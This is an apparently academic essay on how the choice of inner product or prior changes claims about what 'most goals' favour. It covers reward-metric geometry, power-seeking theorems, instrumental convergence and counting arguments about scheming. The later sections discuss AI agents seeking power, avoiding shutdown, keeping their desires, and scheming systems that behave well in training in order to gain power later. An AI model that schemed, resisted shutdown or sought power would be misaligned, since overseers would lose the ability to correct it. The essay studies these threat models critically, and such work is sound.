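Doubling the first coordinate of every vector changes the uniform measure. The region where the first coordinate is larger than the second in absolute value starts with a share of one half, because a quarter turn that takes the first axis to the second swaps the region with the rest of the sphere. After the doubling, a direction is in the region if its original first coordinate was more than half the size of its second. In the plane of these two coordinates, the angle from the first axis is uniform between 0 and 90 degrees, and the doubling moves the region's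 boundary from 45 degrees to 63.4. The region's share therefore rises from 50% to 63.4/90, or 70.5%. The uniform measure is the only probability measure on the sphere that all rotations preserve, so no probability measure is preserved by both the rotations and the doubling.

The proof fails only for d = 1, the case of two outcomes. There are then just two directions, and every invertible linear map either keeps or swaps them.

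### The angular central Gaussian distribution

Stretching the uniform measure gives an angular central Gaussian distribution. *Exact Bayesian Inference for the Bingham Distribution* (2014), which cites work by Tyler from 1987, constructs it by drawing a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance matrix V and dividing the vector by its length. If V is the identity matrix, the result is uniform. For other V, the density of a direction w relative to the uniform measure is

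det(V)^(−1/2) · (wᵀV⁻¹w)^(−d/2).

Multiplying V by a positive constant leaves this density unchanged (*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, 2026), so only the shape of V matters. In the example with the doubled axis, V is diagonal, with first entry 4 and the others 1. The density is then 2^(d−1) at both ends of the stretched axis and 1/2 at right angles to it. On a circle, these values are 2 and 1/2. *Directional distributions and the half-angle principle* (2022) describes the stretch on a circle as pulling probability towards two opposite directions.

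*Fisher-Bingham-like normalizing flows on the sphere* (2025) gives the linear map that reverses the stretch, turning an angular central Gaussian back into the uniform distribution. Every angular central Gaussian is therefore the uniform measure of some inner product, ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀV⁻¹y. The angular central Gaussians and the uniform measures are the same family of distributions.

The vector's covariance matters much more than whether the vector is Gaussian. An elliptical distribution has constant density on ellipsoids of the same shape, and its tails may be much heavier than a Gaussian's. *Background on real and complex elliptically symmetric distributions* (2025) shows that any elliptical distribution centred at zero also has angular central Gaussian directions, and calls the name "a slight misnomer" for this reason. Replacing Gaussian rewards with heavy-tailed elliptical ones that have the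 same V therefore leaves every share of goals unchanged, but the shares do change if the correlations between rewards change or some rewards become more variable than others.

### Policy shares in the two-state world

In the two-state world with γ = 0.5, a goal is a direction in the plane with coordinates p and q. Here p is the gain from leaving state 1 and never returning, and q is the same gain for state 2. Always staying put is best when p and q are both negative. Always switching is best when p is above −q/2 and q is above −p/2. These regions don't depend on the inner product, but the share of goals in each one does. The shares that follow are original calculations, not published results.

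Let P be the canonical representative of (0, 1, 0, 0), which has p = 1 and q = 0, and let Q be the representative of (0, 0, 1, 0), which has p = 0 and q = 1. Canonicalization is linear, so the representative of any other goal is p·P + q·Q, and all the angles we need follow from the cosine c of the angle between P and Q. With equal weight on all four moves, and uniform state and action distributions for EPIC, the values are:

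| Representative | P | Q | Squared length of each | P · Q | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125) | (−0.125, 0.125, 0.375, −0.375) | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.6 |
| Shortest | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3, −0.4) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.667 |
| Levelling, π stays put | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The goals for which staying put is best lie between −P and −Q, so they fill an angle of arccos c. This angle is 53.1, 48.2 or 90 degrees, which is 14.8%, 13.4% or 25% of the full circle.

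The goals for which switching is best lie between 2P − Q and 2Q − P. If we measure in units that give P and Q length 1, each of these edges has squared length 4 + 1 − 4c = 5 − 4c. Their inner product is −2 − 2 + 5c = 5c − 4. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore

(5c − 4)/(5 − 4c),

which is −0.385, −0.286 or −0.8. The angles are 112.6, 106.6 and 143.1 degrees, and the shares are 31.3%, 29.6% and 39.8%. The remaining goals are those for which the agent should go to one particular state and remain there. The table adds a fourth row, for levelling with a reference policy that always switches, where c is 0.8.

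| Representative | Always stay put | Always switch | Go to one state and remain there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 14.8% | 31.3% | 54.0% |
| Shortest | 13.4% | 29.6% | 57.0% |
| Levelling, π stays put | 25.0% | 39.8% | 35.2% |
| Levelling, π always switches | 10.2% | 25.0% | 64.8% |

The claim "most goals favour going to one particular state and remaining there" is true in three rows and false in the other, although the goals and their best policies are the same in every row. The metric in the odd row is also valid, because levelling with any reference policy gives a STARC metric, which is sound and complete.

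Drawing the rewards for the four moves as independent Gaussians of equal variance gives the second row. If that variance is 1, p = r₁₂ + r₂₂ − 2r₁₁ has variance 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and so does q. Both include r₁₁ and r₂₂, each with coefficient 1 in one expression and −2 in the other, so their covariance is −4 and their correlation is −2/3. Two Gaussians with this correlation are both negative with probability 1/4 − arcsin(2/3)/2π, which is 13.4%. Drawing p and q themselves as independent Gaussians gives the third row instead.

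The gap arises because a higher reward for staying in state 1 lowers p and raises q. Random staying rewards therefore tend to make one state clearly the better place to stay, and an agent should usually go there. On the ordinary circle of directions (p, q), the Gaussian table produces an angular central Gaussian that is five times as dense where p = −q as where p = q. Levelling with the stay-put policy removes this effect because it sets both staying rewards to zero before any measurement.

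The 25% for the reference policy in the last two rows also follows from its role as the reference. After levelling with a deterministic policy π, the entries for π's own actions are zero, and each other entry is the gain from deviating from π once. The policy π is optimal when none of these gains is positive. Under the uniform measure, every pattern of signs is equally likely, so π is optimal for a share of 1/2^(|S|(|A|−1)) of goals, which is 1/4 here. With 32 states and 4 actions, this share is 1/2⁹⁶, while the average share of a deterministic policy is 1/2⁶⁴. Using a policy as the reference therefore makes its share about four billion times smaller than average.

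One comparison in the table holds for every inner product, namely that switching is best for at least as large a share of goals as staying put. If staying put is best for some goal, then p and q are negative. Reversing the goal makes them positive, so switching becomes best. An angular central Gaussian has the same density at opposite directions, so the reversed goals make up as large a share as the original ones.

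### Splitting one outcome into two

Utilities over a plain list of outcomes have the symmetry that the dynamics lack, but we still have to choose how to list the outcomes. Among three interchangeable outcomes A, B and C, C is best for 1/3 of goals. Suppose we describe C more finely, as two outcomes C₁ and C₂, and every agent is indifferent between them. The possible preferences are the same as before, but the utility vector now has four entries instead of three.

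We can find the new share by adding a constant to each utility function so that C₁ and C₂ have utility 0. Then C is best when A and B both have negative utility, and these goals lie between (−1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0). Centering turns these two edges into (−3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, −3/4, 1/4, 1/4). Each has squared length 3/4 and their dot product is −1/4, so the cosine is −1/3. The angle is therefore 109.5 degrees, and C's share has fallen to 30.4%. With the original three outcomes, the same steps give a cosine of −1/2 and an angle of 120 degrees.

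If the agents may care about the difference between C₁ and C₂, all four outcomes have separate utilities, and one of the two versions of C is best for half of all goals. Splitting C further pushes the two answers apart (these, too, are original calculations):

| Number of versions of C | C's share if agents are indifferent between them | C's share if each has its own utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
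| 2 | 30.4% | 50% |
| 3 | 29.0% | 60% |
| 10 | 26.4% | 83.3% |

The left column approaches 25% and the right column 100%. The right column is less troubling, since giving each version its own utility introduces new goals. The left column adds no new goals, but its share still changes because two equal entries in a vector contribute twice to its length. The dot product on four outcomes therefore gives C double weight. For random draws, this is equivalent to halving the variance of C's utility, which makes C less likely to be the best or worst outcome.

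Neutrality doesn't determine which share is right. It leads to the dot product for both the list of three outcomes and the list of four, but the two dot products give different shares for goals that can be described using either list.

### Why bilipschitz equivalence does not fix the shares

The choice among STARC metrics may still matter for shares, even though Skalse and colleagues prove that the metrics are all bilipschitz equivalent. This equivalence guarantees very little about shares, because a small change in distance can produce an enormous change in volume.

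Suppose that distances under a second metric are between 1 and 1.1 times those under the first. A small cube on a sphere of dimension n can grow by a factor of up to 1.1 along each of n independent directions, so its volume can grow by a factor of up to 1.1ⁿ. For 32 states and 4 actions, n is 95, and 1.1⁹⁵ is about 8,600. A region that contains 0.01% of goals under the first metric could therefore contain up to 86% under the second. Bilipschitz equivalence preserves which regions have a share of exactly zero, but it generally doesn't preserve the size of nonzero shares.

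This figure, again an original calculation, is a bound, not an estimate. To reach it for a region of any size, a change of metric would have to stretch every direction by the full 10% throughout the region and leave the rest of the sphere unchanged. A more ordinary change stretches only the first axis of the 96-dimensional space of goals by 10%. This raises the density at the two ends of that axis by a factor of 8,600, but very few goals are there. The share of goals within 60 degrees of one end rises almost ninefold but remains below one in a million. The share of goals whose first coordinate is larger than the second in absolute value rises from 50% to 53%.

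Changing the inner product can therefore change the measure of a tiny region a lot, while the measure of a region covering about half the sphere may hardly change. Bilipschitz equivalence isn't enough to prove that a particular claim is robust to this choice, so that needs a separate argument. The metrics in use also differ by much more than 10%. In the two-state world, switching from levelling with the stay-put policy to the shortest representative stretches one direction of the (p, q) plane 2.2 times as much as another.

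### When the dynamics break the symmetry

Durand and colleagues' theorem uses neutrality to single out one inner product. Transitions in an environment are not interchangeable the way candidates on a ballot are, because the dynamics determine which transitions can follow which.

The reward functions (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −2, 0) express the same goal in the two-state world, and the best policy for both is to go to state 2 and stay there. Exchanging the rewards of the two moves out of state 1 leaves the first function unchanged but turns the second into (1, 0, −2, 0), for which the best policy is always to stay in the current state. Because this relabelling can turn equivalent reward functions into ones that express different goals, it doesn't define a map on equivalence classes, and we can't require it to preserve distances between them.

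The only nontrivial relabelling that preserves this world's dynamics swaps the two states. The swap exchanges p and q, so P and Q must have the same length, but the cosine c can still be anything between −1 and 1. The share of goals for which staying put is best can therefore be anything between 0 and 50%. A typical randomly generated environment with 32 states and 4 actions has no nontrivial relabelling that preserves its dynamics. An inner product on its 96-dimensional space of goals has 96 · 97/2 = 4,656 adjustable numbers, only one of which is the irrelevant overall scale. Neutrality would fix all the others if the outcomes were interchangeable, but it fixes none of them in this environment.

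One could apply neutrality to the entries of the reward table before forming any classes. In the two-state world, this gives a unique answer, the same one given by the shortest representative and by independent Gaussian rewards. But it treats table entries alike rather than goals, and the table is open to the same objection as the list of outcomes. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. If rewards depend on the next state and every entry has variance 1, the action's expected reward has variance 1/2. If rewards depend only on states and actions, it has variance 1. The available goals are the same in both cases, but actions with random results are less likely to be very good or very bad in the first.

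### Can the environment supply an inner product?

A better reply is to give up on symmetry and look for an inner product that suits the purpose. We usually want to compare goals by how differently they rate the things an agent might do, and the environment contains a good deal of information about that.

EPIC's coverage distribution is one way to use this information, because it gives more weight to the transitions that matter. Its weakness is that a person has to choose it, as the Mirage reward showed. The choice affects shares of goals as well as distances. If we keep EPIC's canonical rewards for the two-state world but give 80% of the weight to moves out of state 1, going to state 2 and staying there is best for 32.8% of goals, and going to state 1 and staying there is best for 21.6%. With equal weights, each is best for 27.0%. The two states are symmetric, so the whole difference comes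 from the coverage distribution. EPIC also requires state and action distributions for the canonicalization step. Gleave and colleagues show that changing one transition's reward affects the canonical reward more if those distributions make the transition more probable.

Skalse and colleagues argue from the geometry of the polytope of occupancy measures that worst-case regret should be roughly proportional to the angle between two reward functions after projecting them onto the polytope. That angle depends on giving all transitions equal weight. We can avoid this by drawing a policy at random and defining the inner product of two reward functions as the covariance of their returns. The cosine between two reward functions is then the correlation between their returns. This definition uses only returns, so the transitions don't need weights.

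This proposal still needs a distribution over policies, and the uniform distribution over the polytope is a natural candidate. It does not depend on an inner product, because a linear map multiplies all volumes by the same factor. For the kite of the two-state world, it gives a correlation of 5/8 between the returns of P and Q. Staying put is then best for 14.3% of goals and switching for 30.7%. Giving equal probability to the four corners does not depend on coordinates either, and it produces 14.0% and 30.4%. Both pairs of percentages (original calculations) are close to the results for EPIC and the shortest representative, so the 25% from levelling with the stay-put policy looks like the outlier.

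But that outlier also comes from a distribution over policies, one in which the policies nearly always stay put and switch with small, independent random probabilities in the two states. The returns of P and Q are then almost uncorrelated, which gives 25% and 39.8%. These policies would be reasonable to consider if the agent starts out staying put and changes gradually. The environment narrows the choice considerably if we care about all possible policies equally, but whether we should depends on our purpose. Even then, the uniform distribution and the corners give slightly different answers, and a difference that is slight in two dimensions can be large in 96. Listing one action as two also changes the answer, for the same reason that splitting C changed its share.

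An inner product could also come from data. Given a sample of real goals, one can estimate V with Tyler's estimator, which *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* identifies as the maximum-likelihood estimate under an angular central Gaussian model. The measure would then usefully describe a population, but it would no longer be the neutral standard against which Durand and colleagues wanted to compare populations.

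### Infinitely many outcomes

With infinitely many outcomes, the unit sphere has no rotation-invariant probability measure. If there were one, every coordinate would have the same average square, since a rotation can carry any axis to any other. But the squares of a unit vector's coordinates add up to 1, and infinitely many equal numbers cannot. Mandel (2023), in *Introduction to Infinite Dimensional Statistics and Applications*, gives a related result, that no rotation-invariant measure on the whole space gives every ball a positive and finite size. Vershik (2007), in *Does there exist the Lebesgue measure in the infinite-dimensional space?*, describes the limit of the finite-dimensional cases. If the radius grows in proportion to √n, the uniform measures on n-dimensional spheres converge to a sequence of independent Gaussians of equal variance, but such a sequence has infinite length, so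 we can't scale it back to a unit vector. For the length to be finite, as Mandel explains, the variances must have a finite sum, so they must shrink towards zero along some directions, which someone has to choose. Economists who model random preferences over a continuum of prizes also add structure. Ma (2018), in *Random Expected Utility Theory with a Continuum of Prizes*, starts with finitely additive measures on all continuous utility functions of money. To obtain ordinary, countably additive probability measures, Ma restricts the utility functions to those with a continuous derivative, partly because the unit sphere is no longer compact in infinite dimensions.

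## Which claims about "most goals" need rotation invariance

Changing the inner product changes the uniform measure, but many claims about "most goals" don't need full rotation invariance. Some hold under any measure that stays the same when we reverse every preference, and others need only a measure that stays the same when we relabel the outcomes. A claim that needs a weaker symmetry holds under more measures, so it depends less on the choice of inner product.

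### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | What it needs | Measures that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no goals are exactly indifferent between lotteries L and M | A density, no symmetry | Every measure with a density |
| Half of goals prefer M to L | A density and reversal symmetry | The uniform measure of every inner product, and others |
| Each of m outcomes is best for 1/m of goals | A density and permutation symmetry | Any measure with a density that treats the outcomes alike |
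| Every goal has the same share of goals within 60° of it | Rotation invariance | The uniform measure of the inner product that defines the angle |

The utility functions of agents who are indifferent between L and M form a flat slice through the space. The slice has no volume, so any measure with a density assigns it measure zero. If the density is also positive everywhere, every region that contains a ball has positive measure.

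Reversal symmetry means that replacing u with −u leaves the measure unchanged. This replacement turns each agent who prefers M into one who prefers L, so the two groups have equal shares. Ties have measure zero, so each group makes up half.

Permutation symmetry means that relabelling the outcomes leaves the measure unchanged. It does not imply reversal symmetry. If we draw the utilities of A, B and C independently from the same exponential distribution, each outcome is best for a third of agents. But 5/9 of agents prefer a fair coin toss between A and C to B for certain, whereas reversal symmetry would require half.

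Only the last claim in the table requires full rotation invariance. The exact shares of goals within a given angle depend on this kind of claim.

### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as survival and resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this thesis by drawing an agent's desires at random and asking which choices they favour.

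A desire function D gives a number to each of finitely many possible worlds. Gallow calls desires "sampled randomly" when the numbers for different worlds are independent and each has a density that is symmetric around the same mean μ. One result needs the stronger assumption that desires are "sampled normally", which means that all the numbers come from the same Gaussian distribution. After centering and scaling, such a desire function is uniformly distributed on the sphere.

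Random sampling is enough to make the agent equally likely to prefer either of two one-off acts with different expected consequences. Gallow proves this with characteristic functions, but it also follows from reversal symmetry, because replacing every D with 2μ − D leaves the distribution unchanged and reverses the agent's preference between the acts. Random desires therefore create no bias towards survival or resources in a single choice between two acts.

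A bias appears when there are three or more acts. Gallow assumes that each world includes a record of what the agent did, so different acts never lead to the same world. Write P(W) for the probability that an act leads to world W. The act's expected utility is the sum of P(W)·D(W), and under normal sampling its standard deviation is proportional to

√(ΣP(W)²).

The spread of an act's expected utility across agents is 1 if its result is certain and 0.71 if it is a fair coin toss between two worlds. All acts have the same expected utility on average, but the act with the largest spread is most often the best. Given one certain act and two coin tosses over separate pairs of worlds, the certain act is best for 36.6% of agents and each toss is best for 31.7% (an original calculation). The certain act is also worst for 36.6%. Gallow concludes that agents with random desires tend to favour acts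 that leave less to chance.

Permutation and reversal symmetry together don't guarantee this bias. Suppose there are five worlds, half of all agents love exactly one of them and the other half hate exactly one, and each world is equally likely to be the special one. Tiny random differences break any ties. Among agents who love one world, the certain act is best for 20% and each toss for 40%, because a toss covers two worlds. Among agents who hate one world, the certain act is best for 40% and each toss for 30%. Overall, the certain act is best for 30% of agents and each toss for 35%, so the bias favors the tosses instead.

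Independence does not guarantee the result either. The average of two independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as each of them, so with Cauchy desires all three acts are equally likely to be best. Gallow's conditions exclude the Cauchy distribution because it has no mean, but truncating its tails far enough out gives it a mean and keeps the bias as small as we like. The bias against chance therefore depends on the Gaussian assumption, or on another assumption that limits how extreme desires can be.

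Gallow's other two biases need weaker assumptions. One favours keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between a and b, or change them and be certain to end up with a. Keeping them gives access to two worlds, and changing them leads to a third. If the measure treats the three worlds alike, keeping them is better for two thirds of agents.

The other bias favours acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, an agent can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With five prizes, waiting on the first day is better unless the first prize is the best, so under permutation symmetry waiting is better 80% of the time. Gallow's conditions for random sampling allow some desires to vary more than others, which can weaken the bias. If the desire for the first prize varies far more than the rest, the agent takes it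 nearly half the time.

An agent can be biased towards having later choices without being biased towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is biased towards playing, because more plans begin that way. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

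### Counting permuted reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes a counting argument about reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent can shut down for good or enter a room with two states, in either of which it can stay forever. Its reward depends only on the state where it ends up. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. The 3 is on shutdown in two of them and in the room in the other four. The same holds for the highest of any three different rewards, so entering the room is optimal for two thirds of the permuted versions of every such reward function.

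The general argument uses visit distributions, which are occupancy measures that count states instead of transitions. Let F be the set available after one action and F' the set available after another. F contains a copy of F' if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of F' into a member of F. Now suppose a reward function R makes the best member of F' better than everything in F, and apply the same swap to the rewards:

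- Under the swapped rewards, F can earn at least what F' earned under R, because it contains the copy.
- F' now earns only what its copy in F earned under R, which was less.

The swapped reward function therefore favours F. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many permuted versions of R favour F as favour F'.

This argument needs no measure on the sphere because it compares the finitely many permuted versions of a single reward function. Any permutation-symmetric measure on reward functions gives these versions equal weight, so the conclusion also holds when we draw the rewards independently from a uniform, exponential or Gaussian distribution. Turner and colleagues count the permuted versions of a distribution over reward functions, so they can state their results for every distribution, including one that puts all its probability on a single reward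 function.

The exact amount of power a state gives does depend on the distribution. Turner and colleagues define it as

((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the best return available from state s and the expectation runs over reward functions. With independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has power 1/2. A state where the agent can stay or move to one neighbour and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. But if the distribution always puts the only reward on shutdown, then shutdown has the most power.

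The theorem's permutations act on reward functions rather than on equivalence classes. Relabelling can split a class, as it did in the two-state world. The theorem therefore applies to a share of classes only if that share comes from a permutation-symmetric measure on reward functions.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it shows AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. One objection is that the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and does not show that agents would seek enough power to disempower everyone else. Power in the theorem's sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales also seeks it.

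Another objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the rooms, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. For example, if Dreamland has eight states, the rooms have two, and a reward function gives all ten different rewards, then 80% of the function's permutations put the highest reward in Dreamland.

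Thorstad gives defenders of the argument two choices. They can accept the result, in which case building a Dreamland solves the problem. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see the Dreamland states as similar and value them about equally, but then they abandon the counting argument. Adding variants of shutdown to the list changes what most goals favour, just as splitting one outcome into several does.

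Thorstad's strongest objection is that permuted goals are of little use in predicting how a real agent will behave. Someone who assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her could not easily have had those values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it does not make the person more likely to become a criminal. Thorstad objects in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that such theorems leave out the judgment of the people who design AI systems.

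This objection is correct about prediction, because counting permutations is useful for prediction only if the process that produces goals treats the outcomes roughly alike, and upbringing and training don't. But this asymmetry doesn't show which outcomes real goals favor. Thorstad argues that an intelligent system with decent training would learn that disempowering people is wrong, which is an empirical claim about training.

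Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly answered this kind of objection in a 2022 follow-up by moving the symmetry from the agent's goals to the process that selects its behaviour. If changing which outcome we reward reliably changes which outcome the system pursues, most permutations of the reward will lead to the larger set of outcomes. Researchers can test this condition in simulated environments. The result is still about most of the rewards a designer could have specified, and a careful designer does not choose among them at random.

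### What permutation symmetry leaves open

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the convergence thesis with very weak assumptions. Tarsney draws utilities from any distribution that treats outcomes alike, has positive density everywhere and gives zero probability to total indifference. An option's power depends on the set of lotteries that the agent can bring about after choosing it. Four ways of comparing these sets give four results:

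| How the larger set relates to the smaller one | Random agents choose the larger set | What the proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| It contains the smaller set in its interior | With probability 1 | The agent isn't indifferent to everything |
| It contains the smaller set and more | More than half the time | Positive density |
| It contains a relabelled copy and more | At least half the time | Permutation symmetry |
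| It contains a relabelled copy in its interior | More than half the time | Permutation symmetry and positive density |

The claims in the first two rows need no symmetry. Tarsney uses them to support the idea that survival is a common instrumental goal. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and a living agent could usually bring about the same lottery by doing nothing. But this assumes that the agent doesn't care how an outcome comes about. If each world includes what the agent did, as Gallow assumes, no lottery is available after two different acts, so the set of lotteries available after one act can never contain the set available after another. We then need relabelled copies, which require permutation symmetry.

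Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one random agents will tend to choose. In his example, an agent facing four possible outcomes has two options. It can eliminate one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 and 1/2. Permutation-symmetric distributions can put nearly all their weight on either type, so the share of agents that prefer to eliminate an outcome can be close to 0 or close to 1.

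Reversal symmetry is enough to determine the share of agents preferring each option in this case. If we center the utilities, eliminating the worst outcome is worth a third of its distance below the mean, and boosting the best is worth a third of its distance above the mean. Reversing all preferences exchanges these distances, so exactly half of agents prefer each option. With five outcomes, the agent can either eliminate the worst, leaving the other four with probability 1/4 each, or raise the probability of its favourite to 3/7. Reversal symmetry then shows only that at least half of agents prefer to boost their favourite, and the exact share depends on the measure. Both results are original calculations.

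Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis is most informative for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It may predict little about agents in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good options. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

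### Counting arguments about scheming

A scheming AI system behaves well in training to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a counting argument that training will produce such systems. A system that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing the task or getting reward, but a schemer can do so with almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it pursue that goal afterwards. More possible goals therefore lead to scheming than to high reward without it, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

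Carlsmith puts little weight on this strict version. He prefers a looser one, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so scheming deserves serious consideration unless we have reason to think training avoids it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the argument depends on an unsupported principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possible goal. They pointed out that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalize. Of all the functions that fit a set of training examples, nearly all give useless answers on new examples, yet trained networks often do well on them.

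Evan Hubinger, who had made a counting argument of his own, answered that this comparison should count settings of a network's parameters, or programs, instead of functions. Simple functions come up much more often in such a count, so it predicts that networks will generalize. Whether it also predicts scheming depends on how many of those settings or programs produce schemers compared with other systems that do well in training.

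Neither side uses a measure over utility functions. Carlsmith does not say how to weigh one infinite set of goals against another, and the looser version of his argument does not need an exact answer. Belrose and Pope reject equal weights without proposing another measure over goals, and Hubinger's measure is over networks or programs. One could make the strict argument precise with the uniform measure on the sphere, which in high dimension gives a tiny share to the goals close to any specific goal. But not all the other goals would produce schemers, since many give an agent no reason to seek power later. The argument would also assume the uniform measure, which nobody in the dispute defends.

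### Priors that favour simple goals

A simplicity prior gives each program a probability that halves with every extra bit of length. A goal's probability is the total probability of the programs that compute it, so a goal computed by a 50-bit program has probability at least a fixed constant times 2⁻⁵⁰.

Such a prior cannot be rotation-invariant if there are three or more outcomes. Rotations can take a goal that has positive probability to infinitely many others. Invariance would require all of them to have that same probability, so the total would exceed 1. There are also only countably many programs, so the prior puts all its weight on a countable set of goals, which has probability zero under the uniform measure.

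The weaker symmetries also fail, though by different amounts. Reversing a goal takes only a short instruction to multiply by −1. If that instruction is 3 bits long, the total probability of goals that prefer M to L is within a factor of 8 of the total for goals that prefer L to M. Ties no longer have probability zero, because indifference between two outcomes is easy to program.

Permutations can add much more to a program's length. Describing a typical permutation of 1,000 outcomes takes about 8,500 bits, so most of a simple goal's permuted versions have very long programs. Swapping two of the outcomes takes only about 20 bits. If Turner and colleagues' argument uses such a swap, it now shows only that goals favouring the larger set of options are at least about a millionth as probable as those favouring the smaller one, though they may be far more probable.

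A simplicity prior depends on the programming language, just as the uniform measure depends on the inner product. Changing the language changes each goal's probability by at most a constant factor, but a factor of 2²⁰ is enough to reverse most claims about "most goals".

### From a share of goals to a probability

The probability that training produces a goal with some property depends on the data, the learning method and the system's starting parameters. Together these define a probability distribution over goals, assuming the system has goals at all. If the distribution's density relative to the uniform measure never exceeds K, the probability of any region is at most K times the region's share of the uniform measure. Without a bound on the density, a region's small share does not limit how likely training is to produce a goal in it.

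In the example with 32 states and 4 actions, suppose training almost always produces a goal within 60 degrees of the intended one. The density of trained goals in that region must then average about 11 million times the uniform density. Successful training produces this kind of concentration, so the large ratio doesn't make the supposition implausible.

The accuracy of a learned reward function depends heavily on the learning method. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, under random coverage, regression came within about 4 degrees of the true reward, while one adversarial method was 102 degrees away. The researchers could measure these errors because they knew the true reward. An agent's own goals are harder to observe, so we can't assume that its training was as accurate as regression or as inaccurate as the adversarial method.
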